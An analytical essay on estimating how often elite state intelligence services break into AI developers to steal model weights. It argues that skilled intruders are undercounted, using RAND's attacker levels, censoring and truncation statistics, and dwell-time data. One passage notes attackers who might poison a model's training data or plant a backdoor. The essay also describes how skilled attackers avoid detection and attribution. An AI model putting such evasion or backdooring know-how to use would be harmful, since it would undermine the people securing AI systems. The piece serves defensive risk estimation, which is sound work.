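# Estimating state intrusion rates when the most skilled attackers are least likely to be detected

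## What is being estimated, and what the record of known intrusions leaves out

An intrusion rate is the number of times per year that a given kind of attacker breaks into an organisation of a given kind. Analysts usually estimate it by collecting reported break-ins, sorting them by attacker, and dividing by the number of organisations and the years of observation. This works tolerably for much ordinary crime, since a ransomware gang has to announce itself to get paid. It may work badly for the best state intelligence services, whose operators try not to be noticed. If they are better at this than other attackers, too few of their break-ins will be reported, and the estimate will fall furthest below the true rate for the attackers who can do the most damage.

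The companies that train advanced AI models have a particular reason to care about intrusions, because anyone who copies a model's weights, the very large set of numbers it learned in training, can run the model. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, noted in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure the numbers fit into, but may be able to infer it from the weights. The stolen copy can then be run without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

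No one can take back a stolen copy of a model, and nothing goes missing to reveal the theft, because the original stays in place. By 2024 RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites concern Meta and Mistral, and both leaks became known because the models turned up outside the companies' control. A state that kept its copy to itself would give the developer no such sign, so the developer would go on planning as if it held the only copy. One undetected success per decade would be negligible for most kinds of crime, but it matters here because one success may be all the attacker wants.

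### Five levels of attacker, five levels of security

Analysts need a scale to define "the best state services" precisely. The one commonly used in AI security comes from the same RAND report, which drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The scale sorts attacks into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and pairs each with a security level, SL1 to SL5, which is the protection a system needs to withstand that kind of attack.

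| Attacker level | Comparable effort | Typical cases | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | SL1: likely thwarts them |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2: likely thwarts most |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: likely thwarts them |
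| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies | SL4: likely thwarts most |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, years of work, up to $1 billion, with state resources | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest | SL5: could plausibly claim to thwart most |

RAND defines OC5 as an operation with up to roughly the capability of 1,000 people who spend years on it, with a total budget of up to $1 billion. Their skills in fields such as cybersecurity, human intelligence and physical operations are years ahead of anything publicly known. They also have legal cover, the ability to intercept communications networks, and infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades.

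The scale grades operations, not organisations. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, and reserves OC5 for the few operations those nations care about most. The same agency can therefore run operations at both levels. Here, a "top-tier state attacker" means one of the most capable state institutions *running a top-priority operation*. A report that a famous state hacking group has broken into a company does not by itself show that the intrusion was OC5.

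The levels also rest on expert judgement, which is less reliable for the higher levels. RAND's interviewees largely agreed about what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do, but agreed much less about OC4 and OC5. On defence, some thought that SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. One would expect roughly this much disagreement if few people have seen much of the top tier at work.

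Still, later work has kept using the scale. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the definitions unchanged and extends them from weights to research know-how. The most ambitious use so far is a draft standard for the top level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which takes OC5 as its main adversary, with the same figures of 1,000 people and $1 billion. It was written for a task force, founded in March 2025, of security engineers from AI labs, government specialists and data centre operators. The acknowledged contributors include the security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic. The aim is that by 2028 or 2029 a lab could put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1, dated March 2026, therefore concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings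 and hardware.

The labs do not yet have this defence. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 unattainable. A year later, Nevo wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against top-priority state operations. According to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), builders could now use proven technology to construct a special-purpose SL5 facility for running trained models, if its users accept limited connectivity and fixed software. Press reports that Faisal summarises in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (2026) put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, though Anthropic disputes them.

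### The target rate

The quantity to estimate is the top-tier compromise rate, which is the expected number of successful OC5 intrusions per firm per year, whether or not anyone discovers them. Exposure is measured in firm-years, each representing one firm observed for one year. If analysts could see everything that happened to twenty firms over five years (100 firm-years) and two OC5 intrusions occurred, the observed rate would be 0.02 per firm-year.

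The rate counts new intrusions, so an intruder who stays for four years adds only one to the count. RAND notes that most advanced persistent threats (long-running intrusion campaigns, typically by states) go on for years before anyone discovers them. Even a low annual rate can therefore mean that many firms are compromised at once. If the rate were 0.05 per firm-year and the average stay were four years, there would be 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 intruders per firm at any given moment, so close to one firm in five would have an intruder inside.

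Counting successful intrusions requires a threshold for success, and RAND's is usable. When RAND asked experts how feasible various attacks were, it told them to count an attack as successful if it directly advanced the attacker towards the model weights, even if further steps remained. Running code on a random company device with no useful permissions did not count. By the same rule, a whole intrusion is successful if it gives the attacker access that brings them materially closer to the protected asset.

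That threshold separates the target from three other numbers that people quote in the same breath.

The compromise rate equals the rate of attempts multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the two factors require different evidence. RAND's feasibility scores, which run from 1 to 5, roughly express how likely a single operation at a given level is to succeed in a given attack against an average technology company with SL1 defences. They don't measure how many such operations states launch, or against whom, so the compromise rate can't be calculated from the scores alone.

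Entry to a business network is another, and usually a much larger one. In September 2026 researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of a rival's AI model, as CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported. The entry was embarrassing, but it would count as a successful intrusion only if it brought the attackers closer to the weights. A team of three would in any case belong several levels below OC5.

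The rate of weight theft is the compromise rate times the share of intrusions in which the weights are taken, plus the rate of leaks by routes that need no intrusion. An intruder who gets close to the weights must still copy them out, and RAND points out that frontier models take up terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. Some intruders may not want the weights. Thiergart and colleagues also worry about attackers who would tamper with a model's training data or plant a backdoor. Without breaking in, an attacker can still train an imitation on a model's outputs, which is called distillation.

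### From break-in to database

In a hypothetical case, an OC5 team enters an AI developer's network through a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the vendor, and moves through the network to a server from which it can access the weights. This is one successful intrusion under the definition above, but four more things must happen before it appears in an analyst's spreadsheet.

An intrusion by a state service enters the record only if somebody detects it. That might be the firm's own staff, an outside security company, or a government that finds the stolen material elsewhere. The Hacktron researchers reported their own break-in, but a state service has no reason to do so. If the attackers erase their traces, or the firm deletes its logs before anyone checks them, the intrusion is left out of the record. Skilled attackers plainly have the means and the motive to avoid detection, but whether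 they escape it more often is an empirical question.

After an intrusion is detected, an investigator has to attribute it to the right tier. This is difficult because OC5 is defined by headcount, budget and priority, while the investigator sees only tools and behaviour. RAND's levels are cumulative, so an OC5 team can do anything an OC2 hacker can. It also has a reason to use simpler methods, since every use of a valuable zero-day risks exposing it, as RAND observes. A prudent team will save its best tools for targets it can't breach any other way. An investigator who finds a stolen password and some off-the-shelf malware may reasonably attribute the intrusion to a criminal group. If an OC5 team was responsible, the record will have one too few intrusions at OC5 and one too many at OC3. The opposite error is also possible, because a firm breached by an ordinary criminal may prefer to blame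 a major power.

Next, someone who knows about the intrusion has to disclose it. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they were aware of had never become public. Somebody had detected these attacks, so the experts' remark is not quite evidence that top-tier attackers go undetected, though people often cite such remarks that way. The attacks stayed out of the public record for some later reason, perhaps secrecy rules or a victim's wish for quiet. Attacks that no one noticed are additional to these, and are missing from the experts' private tally as well. The attacker doesn't control disclosure, but skill can still affect it, because a government may be more inclined to conceal that it has spotted an operation if the operation is remarkable.

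Last, the dataset's compiler has to find the case and be able to code it. A usable entry needs a victim, a rough date and a tier. An official's vague reference to "a technology company" provides none of these, and the most serious cases may well be the ones that become public only through such references.

### Notation

The true compromise rate is r, and the detection probability d is the chance that a successful intrusion becomes a known one within a stated period. Although d is called a detection probability, it covers all four steps, up to and including entry in the dataset. A subscript gives the tier, so r₅ and d₅ belong to OC5. Known OC5 intrusions then accumulate at a rate of r₅d₅, and an analyst should expect N × r₅ × d₅ of them over N firm-years. This assumes correct tier labels; with mislabelling, r₅d₅ loses some cases to other tiers and gains a few from them. The stated period matters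 because discovery takes time. An intrusion from last year has had less chance to surface than one from 2019, so recent years will appear to have had fewer intrusions than they did.

Because d is a product of conditional probabilities, modest losses at each step compound. Suppose, for illustration, that an OC5 intrusion has a 0.3 chance of being detected, then a 0.5 chance of being correctly attributed, 0.4 of being disclosed and 0.8 of being entered in the dataset. The product is 0.048, or about one case in twenty. If the corresponding probabilities for an OC3 intrusion are 0.8, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.8, the product is 0.256. The OC3 intrusion is then more than five times as likely to appear in the dataset, although the two tiers differ by less than a factor of three at every step.

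If d were the same at every tier, the record would understate all the rates by the same factor and still show the right mix of attackers. If d falls as skill rises, the record understates the rates of the most skilled attackers by more. RAND drew the qualitative conclusion in 2024 that an analysis based purely on detected operations would systematically underestimate how frequent advanced attacks are, but the size of the error depends on d₅. If a dataset covers 200 firm-years and contains one known OC5 intrusion, the best estimate of r₅d₅ is 0.005. That same record implies a true rate of 0.01, or one top-tier intrusion per firm per century, if d₅ is 0.5, and a rate of 0.5, or one every two years, if d₅ is 0.01. The problem is to say something defensible about r₅ when the record yields only r₅d₅, nobody has measured d₅ directly, and there is good reason to suspect that d₅ is the smallest of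 the five values of d.

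## How undetected intrusions are missing: censoring, truncation and selection

Whether an analyst can correct for missing cases depends on why they are missing. Medical statisticians have worked on this problem for decades, because patients move away, drop out of trials or are still alive when the trial ends. Most of the terms these statisticians use also apply to intrusions. But a firm with no reported intrusion is not equivalent to a patient who is still alive, because the firm may have had an intrusion that nobody detected.

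### Patients who leave a trial

Suppose a cancer study closes after 30 months and one of its patients is still alive. The researchers know only that her survival time exceeds 30 months. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored, meaning that they have a lower limit for the time but not its exact value. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, also count patients as censored if they drop out of contact or if some other event makes further follow-up impossible.

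The Kaplan-Meier estimate is the standard way to use these partial facts. Each time a patient dies, the researcher multiplies the running survival probability by 1 − d/n, where d is the number of deaths at that moment and n is the number of patients under observation just before it. A censored patient counts towards n only until she leaves. This amounts to assuming that she then fares like the patients who stayed. The censoring is non-informative if that is true, and the estimate is sound. If the patients who leave are sicker than those who stay, the censoring is informative and the survival estimate is too high.

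In an invented trial of 100 patients, nobody dies in the first six months, and then 20 patients leave because they are too ill to continue. Over the next six months, 8 of the 80 who stayed die, as do 12 of the 20 who left. True one-year survival is 80%, but the Kaplan-Meier estimate is 72/80, or 90%, because the researchers never see the deaths among the patients who left.

In real trials this is hard to establish, because the evidence would be what later happened to the patients who left. In the melanoma trial SWOG S1801, some patients received the drug pembrolizumab both before and after surgery, and the rest only after it. According to a reanalysis, *Neoadjuvant followed by adjuvant pembrolizumab in melanoma*, about 17.5% of the patients who had the drug before surgery dropped out of the analysis within six months, compared with 11.9% of the others. Side effects may have removed the frailer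 patients, who were perhaps also more likely to relapse, but this is only a suspicion.

Holmes, Sikazwe and colleagues (2018), in *Estimated mortality on HIV treatment*, traced missing patients, though in a treatment programme rather than a trial. Clinics in Zambia had lost touch with 28,111 of 165,464 adults on HIV treatment. The researchers sent health workers to find a random sample of 2,892 of the lost patients, and learned whether the patient was alive in 2,163 cases. About 17% of the lost patients had died. Including these deaths raised estimated two-year mortality from 1.9% to 7.0%. The researchers could trace the lost patients because the clinics had their names.

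Patients can drop out of a study for reasons connected with their health without biasing an estimate, provided the researchers have recorded those reasons. *A meaningful prediction of functional decline in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* gives the example of poor lung function in ALS, a disease that progressively destroys muscle control. If patients drop out because their lungs are failing, and the study has measured lung function, the researchers can compare them with patients who had equally poor lung function but stayed. They can't make that comparison if patients left because of a decline that nobody measured. Censoring is informative, in the strict sense, when it depends on the outcome even after the analyst has adjusted for everything on record.

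### A firm with no known compromise

A firm whose staff have found no top-tier intrusion by the end of the study may already have had one. Its first intrusion might lie in the future, or might have happened in the first week of the study. A patient seen alive at 30 months is right-censored, because the death must come later than that. The firm can't be treated the same way, because its clean record sets no lower limit on the time to first intrusion. Insurers have the same difficulty when they sell cyber policies. UNSW BusinessThink's *Data breach reporting crisis*, which summarises research on American breach notices, explains that insurers cannot be sure a new customer isn't already compromised.

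The time until the firm's first *known* intrusion is right-censored. If one of twenty firms has a known top-tier compromise within five years, the Kaplan-Meier curve ends at 95%. That is a fair estimate of the share of firms at which no top-tier compromise becomes known in five years. Reading it as the share that no top-tier attacker has broken into requires assuming that d₅ equals 1.

An incident list, by contrast, has one row for each known intrusion. Undetected intrusions have no rows at all, rather than rows with blank cells, so the analyst does not know how many there were. Statisticians call this kind of selection truncation.

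American breach notices show how truncation distorts a list. Companies must report a breach to the Washington Attorney General if it affects more than 500 residents of the state, while Indiana requires a report of every breach that affects its residents. Avanzi, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency*, found that 90% of the breaches on Washington's list affected more than 500 residents, compared with 7% on Indiana's. This gap reflects the reporting rules rather than a preference for large targets among hackers in Washington. Because the statute sets a known cut-off, an analyst can compare the two states fairly by looking only at breaches above it. Analysts have no known cut-off for the level of skill above which intrusions go unrecorded, and there is probably no sharp one, because the chance of detection probably falls gradually as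 skill rises.

The problem is still informative censoring in a broad sense, since observation is incomplete and the incompleteness depends on what the analyst wants to study. The term is a useful warning that standard survival methods will give misleading results, but it wrongly suggests that there is a list of missing cases, like the Zambian clinics' list of names. Clark and colleagues say that little bias is likely if few patients are lost, but an analyst of intrusions, unlike a medical researcher, can't check how many cases are missing.

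The term also fits exactly in a narrower sense. Suppose there were a complete list of intrusions, including the undetected ones, with the time each took to discover. An intruder who finishes the job after 60 days, wipes the logs and leaves has largely ended the chance of discovery, so the time to discovery on that list would be censored at about 60 days. If better attackers clean up more often, the censoring would be informative. But only someone with the complete list could do this analysis.

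### Skill as the unrecorded common cause

Statisticians classify missing data by what determines which values are missing. Data are, confusingly, called *missing at random* if the chance that a value is missing depends only on recorded information. They are *missing not at random* if that chance still depends on the missing value itself among cases with the same recorded information.

The concept of data missing not at random applies most directly to a table of firms, because every firm has a row whether or not anyone has discovered an intruder there. If a column records whether an OC5 team has broken in, the only answer anyone can enter with confidence is yes, since a firm can discover an intruder but can hardly prove that it has never had one. The column is therefore blank both for firms that have never had such a break-in and for firms where nobody has discovered it. These values are missing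 not at random even if all attackers are equally easy to catch.

Differences in attacker skill make this worse. If a criminal gang (OC3) breaks into one AI developer and an OC5 team breaks into another with the same staff, budget and monitoring software, the two firms will look identical in the analyst's data. But if skill helps attackers hide, the gang's intrusion is more likely to be discovered. Skill determines which tier's rate an intrusion should count towards and also affects whether it is counted at all, so it is a common cause of the quantity under study and of the gap in the data.

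Adjusting for firm size, industry or security spending would remove the part of the bias due to those variables, but not the part due to attackers' skill, because investigators can estimate skill only for intrusions they have already detected. In an ALS trial, by contrast, a researcher who suspects that lung function affects dropout can measure it in every patient on the first day, before anyone drops out.

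### One hundred intrusions, 86 of them found

An invented example shows how much a modest number of missing rows can matter. One hundred intrusions begin on day 1, and investigators look for them for 365 days. Ordinary criminals carry out eighty of them, and the discovery times for these follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 days, which means the chance of discovery on any given day is the same however long the intruder has been inside. A state service carries out the other twenty, which have a mean time to discovery of 1,000 days.

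Investigators find practically all the criminal intrusions within the year. The chance that they find a given state intrusion is 1 − e^(−365/1000), or about 0.31, so they find about six of the twenty. The list therefore has about 86 rows. The six state intrusions on it took 171 days to find on average, far below 1,000, because an intrusion that takes longer than a year can't get onto the list. Mean time to discovery among the listed cases is

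(80 × 10 + 6.1 × 171) / 86.1 ≈ 21 days.

The true mean is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 208 days. Omitting just 14% of the intrusions makes the list's mean wrong by a factor of ten. The state service accounts for 20% of all the intrusions but only 7% of those on the list. The median changes little, from 9.7 days for all the intrusions to 7.7 for those on the list, so an analyst who looked only at medians would not notice the problem.

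If the analyst now receives the 14 missing rows, which record only that each intrusion began on day 1 and was still undiscovered on day 365, the Kaplan-Meier curve correctly shows 14% of intrusions still undiscovered at the end of the year. This is ordinary right censoring, and it is non-informative because observation stops on the same day for every intrusion. Without those rows, the curve falls to zero before the year ends, as though every intrusion had been discovered.

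The six state intrusions on the list at least hint at a group that takes longer to discover, but better concealment would remove that hint. If the state service's mean time to discovery were 10,000 days instead of 1,000, investigators would expect to find fewer than one of its twenty intrusions in the year. The true mean for all intrusions would rise to 2,008 days, while the mean on the list would fall to about 12. A shorter average time to discovery might therefore reflect quicker defenders, or attackers who hide so well that their cases no longer enter the average. These figures only illustrate the mechanism, and how long real state intruders stay hidden would have to be measured.

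### Late, misattributed and secret cases

An intrusion that nobody ever detects is truncated from every incident list, and the firm it hit looks the same in the data as any other firm with no recorded intrusion.

An intrusion can enter a dataset only if it is discovered and reported before the dataset closes. Statisticians call this *right truncation*. Sangari and Dallal, in *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents*, cite a major breach at Marriott that happened in 2014 and became public in 2018. A dataset that closed in 2016 would have missed it, while one that closed in 2019 could have recorded it in full. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, illustrate the resulting bias with people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. Anyone in that sample whose symptoms began on 31 March must have died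 in under five days, so the sample makes the time from symptoms to death look shorter than it was.

If an investigator finds an OC5 intrusion but attributes it to a criminal gang, the case is misclassified. It still has a row in the dataset, so the total number of intrusions is right. For an analyst who keeps only the OC5 rows, however, the effect is the same as truncation, because the case is absent from that subset. A misclassified case is easier to correct than an undetected one because the evidence is on file, and another investigator may recognise the tools years later.

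An intrusion that a firm detects but keeps secret is in the firm's own records but missing from an outside analyst's data. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) treats incident reporting as largely a regulatory problem, because companies gain little by volunteering bad news. Many incidents seem to go unreported. *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations* (2026) cites an estimate that only about 3% of incidents appear in public reports. Avanzi and colleagues report that breach notifications in Australia rose by 712% in the year after notification became compulsory. Much of that increase presumably came from more reporting rather than more breaches.

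Laws, surveys and confidential sharing can reveal intrusions that someone has detected and kept secret, but not those that nobody has detected. Even a partial disclosure helps. If a government announced that it knew of twelve more top-tier intrusions but refused to give details, those twelve would no longer be truncated, because the analyst would know how many there were.

### What a correction for late reports can restore

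Statisticians know how to handle intrusions that are reported late. Insurers have long had to estimate claims that are "incurred but not reported" (IBNR), which are losses that have happened but that the insurer has not yet heard about. They arrange the reports in a triangle. *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents* (2024) applies this idea to data breaches. Each row is the month in which breaches occurred, and each column is the number of months that passed before someone reported them. The old rows are full, but the recent rows have blanks on the right because those months of delay have not yet passed. The statistician fills in the blanks from the pattern of the old rows. The triangle has no column for breaches that are never reported, so the method does not estimate them.

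Sangari and Dallal correct for reporting delays by estimating the share of incidents that become public within a given time and dividing the reported count by that share. If 60% of incidents surface within a year, then 30 reported incidents from a month that is now a year old imply 50 in total. To estimate the shares, they first set the share at the greatest age in the data to 1, which treats every incident as public by that age. They then fit a curve that allows for longer delays, with a penalty on delays of more than ten years, but under this curve too every incident eventually surfaces. They describe their result as the number of incidents that will eventually be reported, and note that some smaller ones may never be reported.

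Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2023) made the most thorough attempt to correct counts of cyber incidents for reporting delays, in *Time dynamics of cyber risk*. They took 111,253 incidents from Advisen, a commercial database, and separated two delays. The delay from an incident to the first notice of it had a mean of 182 days and a median of 33, a skew similar to the one in the invented example. The delay from that notice to an entry in the database had a mean of 836 days. Because a low count for a recent month could mean few incidents or slow reports, they modelled the number of incidents and the delays jointly. The raw counts of malicious incidents seemed to level off or drop in recent years, but the corrected counts grew exponentially.

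The corrected series is better for judging whether cybercrime is rising. But it estimates only the "total observable count". The method assumes that the database will contain all the cases after some fixed number of months, so the total excludes any intrusion that never surfaces.

Extending the earlier example to ten years shows the difference. On the first day of each year, 100 new intrusions begin, 80 by criminals and 20 by the state service. If state intrusions take 1,000 days to find on average, then by the end of the tenth year investigators have found 99 or 100 of the intrusions from year one and 86 of those from year ten. In the older years, about 87% of cases surfaced within twelve months, so a delay correction divides 86 by 0.87 and gives about 99, close to the true 100. If nobody ever finds the state intrusions, investigators find 80 cases from every year, all within twelve months,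 and the correction factor is 1. The corrected count is then 80 instead of 100, and another decade of data would not change it.

Seaman and colleagues explain why a good fit to right-truncated data doesn't show that an estimate of the missing cases is right. Such data can show how delays are distributed among cases that surface within the observation window, but not what share of all cases those are. The likelihood of the data would be the same whether the share was nearly all or one in a thousand. A fitted curve gives a figure for the share only by extrapolating beyond the observed delays. They warn in particular that a fraction of the population may have much longer delays than the rest, as some COVID-19 patients on ventilators might. Intrusions by a well-hidden state service would be such a fraction.

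Eling and colleagues tested separately for selection bias by comparing incidents in the six months before and after American states introduced breach notification laws. They reasoned that if firms had been disclosing only certain kinds of incident, the mix of losses and victims should have shifted once disclosure became compulsory. It did not shift in most states, and they concluded that selection was not a serious concern in their data. The test is sensible for disclosure, but a firm cannot report an intrusion it hasn't discovered, so undetected intrusions are missing both before and after the law. The test also covered only incidents involving personal data, so it would leave out an intrusion in which only model weights were stolen.

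Avanzi and colleagues call the remaining factor the *reporting propensity*, the ratio of breaches reported to breaches that occurred. They don't estimate it, but assume that it stays roughly constant over time within each state because the legal definition of a reportable breach stays the same. Reported breaches would then rise and fall in proportion to real ones. On that assumption, they can infer that breaches were fairly stable until 2020 and have increased since, but not how many occurred. Comparing tiers of attacker would also require assuming that the reporting propensity is the same for an OC5 team as for a ransomware gang.

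## Does detection fall as attackers become more skilled?

Most people in security would expect an OC5 team to be less likely to get caught than a ransomware gang. The usual argument is that skilled attackers leave fewer traces, and defenders find intrusions by their traces, so defenders detect a smaller share of the intrusions by skilled attackers. The list of known intrusions therefore underrepresents skilled attackers.

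Each step of the argument may fail to hold. Attackers who could leave fewer traces may not bother to. Defenders may look much harder for spies than for petty thieves, which would partly make up for the fewer traces. And a case reaches the list only if somebody also attributes and publishes it, which may happen more readily for a spectacular state operation than for a dull one. The important quantity in the end is the skill-detection link, the function that gives the detection probability d for each level of attacker skill. The argument predicts that d falls as skill rises.

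The first premise, that detection falls as attackers become more skilled, rests mostly on common sense. Buchanan, a scholar of cyber conflict, wrote in The Cipher Brief's *Mitigating “The Legend of Sophistication” in Cyber Operations* that skilled operators are probably less prone to the slips that give an operation away, all else being equal. His longer paper, the Belfer Center's *The Legend of Sophistication in Cyber Operations*, gives examples of both less and more skilled attackers. After breaches at the British telecoms company TalkTalk in 2015, police fairly quickly arrested three teenagers and a 20-year-old. The operators of a toolkit called Project Sauron, who took great care over secrecy, worked for at least five years before anyone publicly exposed them. But Sauron is available as an example only because two security companies eventually found it, and nobody can cite a team that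 was never caught.

### How long attacks take to become public

The closest thing to a statistical test is in Oppenheimer's *How the process of discovering cyberattacks biases our understanding of cybersecurity* (2024). He criticized social scientists for either ignoring the attacks missing from their data or assuming that the missing attacks resemble the reported ones. So he set out the steps from attack to discovery to public report and looked for where bias could enter.

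His data came from existing collections of cyberattacks by or against the governments of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. He added the date of each attack, the date the media first reported it, and the characteristics of the attackers and their techniques. He then analysed the delays with survival models, which estimate how features of an attack shorten or lengthen the time until the media report it.

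Oppenheimer found that the delay depended on whether the attacker was a state and on whether the attack aimed at the confidentiality of information (stealing it), its integrity (altering it) or its availability (cutting off access to it). He argued that the missing attacks probably resemble the reported ones that took longest to surface, and concluded that they are least likely to come from non-state actors or to target availability. By this reasoning, a state's theft of model weights is among the kinds of attack most likely to be missing, because it comes from a state and doesn't target availability.

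Oppenheimer was mainly interested in the debate over whether states hold back from serious attacks. Scholars sometimes infer restraint from the small number of such attacks on record, but he argues that they may not be seeing the attacks. An AI developer makes the same inference if it has detected no intrusions and concludes that foreign services have left it alone.

We have to assume that the kinds of attack that surface slowly are also the kinds most likely to be missing, but the assumption is reasonable. It holds if hiding well both delays an attack's discovery and makes the attack more likely never to surface. Suppose that one kind of attack has a 50% chance of surfacing in any given year and another has a 5% chance. After ten years, about 0.1% of the first kind and 60% of the second are still unknown. The slow kind makes up nearly all the missing cases, as Oppenheimer supposes.

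But the delays come only from attacks that did surface, and other explanations fit them equally well. An operation that lasts two weeks and leaves little evidence may surface at once or not at all. If many operations are like that, the unreported attacks will resemble the reported ones that surfaced fastest. Some attacks may also go unreported because they are trivial. Journalists are unlikely to cover an hour's outage on a minor agency's website, and non-state actors presumably cause many such outages. Because Oppenheimer measures delay up to the first media report, his delays depend on how newsworthy an attack is as well as how well it was concealed.

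His comparison also reflects differences other than skill. States and non-state actors have different goals, and a gang that shuts down a hospital's computers for ransom can hardly hide the attack. Victims and governments may treat the two differently as well, perhaps by waiting a year to disclose a state intrusion they have discovered. Such a delay would lower d without showing that the attackers were good at hiding.

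### Dwell times

Incident-response firms, which investigate break-ins for victims, publish a more direct figure called dwell time, the number of days between an attacker's entry and the first detection. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers more than 500,000 hours of investigations by the Google-owned firm in 2025. The median dwell time was 14 days across all cases and 122 days for cyber espionage.

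Some state-linked intruders stay far longer. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes a campaign against American law firms, software providers and technology companies by attackers whom Google suspects of links to China. The intruders went undetected for a mean of 393 days, which isn't directly comparable with the median of 122 days because a few very long cases can raise a mean. Their long stays help explain why investigators could reconstruct so little. Mandiant gives 90 days as the standard period for which companies keep logs, and in many of the BRICKSTORM cases the records of the original entry had expired before anyone looked. In several others, the malware was no longer on the affected systems and investigators learned of it only from old backups, so these intrusions could easily have gone undetected.

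All these figures cover only intrusions that somebody found, so they understate the true dwell time for the reasons illustrated by the invented example of one hundred intrusions. When Google announced the BRICKSTORM findings in September 2025, it warned that companies might keep finding traces for at least two more years, according to Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years*. The average of 393 days excludes those later discoveries.

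A good part of the gap between 14 and 122 days comes from the attackers' aims rather than their skill. Even a highly skilled extortionist would have a short dwell time. In 44% of the ransomware cases that Mandiant investigated, the victim first heard of the intrusion from the attackers, who wanted to be paid. In *M-Trends 2026*, the announcement that accompanied the report, Kutscher (2026) describes criminal groups as optimising for immediate impact and espionage groups for persistence.

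Mandiant's other category with long dwell times is North Koreans who take remote IT jobs at foreign companies under false identities. The median dwell time in these cases was also 122 days, but an employee with a company login doesn't need elite hacking skills to go unnoticed for four months. The dwell times therefore support the claim that attackers who want to stay hidden do so for longer than attackers who don't, which is weaker than the premise that the most skilled attackers are least likely to be detected. The weaker claim is still useful for studying the theft of model weights, since a state thief would normally want to stay hidden. But dwell times are little help in estimating how much harder an OC5 team is to find than an OC4 team that also wants to stay hidden. They also don't measure the probability of detection, which analysts can measure only with evidence from outside the incident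 record.

### Skill available and skill used

Defenders see what attackers do, which may be much less than what they are capable of. In the Belfer Center paper, Buchanan distinguishes sophisticated actors from sophisticated operations and argues that sophisticated actors have good reasons to run unsophisticated operations. Publicly available tools cost less and need less training. Investigators can learn less from them about who the attacker was. And if defenders discover a custom tool in one place, they can search for it everywhere else. Attackers therefore have an incentive to use the least sophisticated capability that will do the job, which Buchanan calls the conservation of sophistication.

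His main example is the Equation group, which is quite likely a division of the US National Security Agency. The Russian security company Kaspersky exposed the group in 2015, and its analysts called it probably the most advanced attacker they had ever seen. Researchers believe the group used its most remarkable tool only about five times, against very carefully selected victims.

The chance of detection depends on the skill used in an operation, whereas the OC levels describe the skill available to the attacker. Suppose an elite service uses ordinary methods in 60% of its operations and its best methods in the other 40%, and victims notice half of the ordinary operations and 5% of the best ones. They then notice 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.32, or 32%, of all its operations, far more than the 5% one would expect from its best work alone. But 94% of the operations they notice are ordinary (0.30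 out of 0.32), so someone who studied only the known cases would conclude that the service rarely uses its best methods.

An OC5 team attacking an AI developer will presumably use whatever methods it needs to get in. If OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, as disputed press reports claim, such a team might succeed with methods well below its best. The developer would then be more likely to notice the intrusion than the team's full capability suggests.

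This is only partly reassuring. A team that picks a simple tool can still use it patiently and carefully, so simple methods don't imply ordinary odds of detection. They also make investigators more likely to mistake the team for criminals. Detection would then go up and correct attribution would go down, and the net effect could be to raise or lower d₅.

Research on how often attackers choose simple methods is less relevant to the most skilled attackers than it appears. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) describes an attacker who pays up front to turn a software flaw into a working attack, then earns money from every machine that still has the flaw. The number of such machines shrinks exponentially as owners install updates. While enough remain, building a second attack isn't worth the expense, so the attacker keeps using the first. The model predicts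 that attackers will mostly use one flaw per software version, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to adopt new ones. These predictions held up in data on two million attack signatures recorded by the security firm Symantec.

But the model describes mass attackers, and Allodi and colleagues expressly exclude the specialised groups that go after a few valuable targets. Part of the logic carries over to spy agencies, which also pay a high price for a new attack and may lose it by using it. The profit calculation does not carry over, because a team that wants one company's model weights gains nothing from ten thousand other vulnerable machines. The team also may not get a second try if its first attempt alerts the target, so it could reasonably decide to spend more than it needs to.

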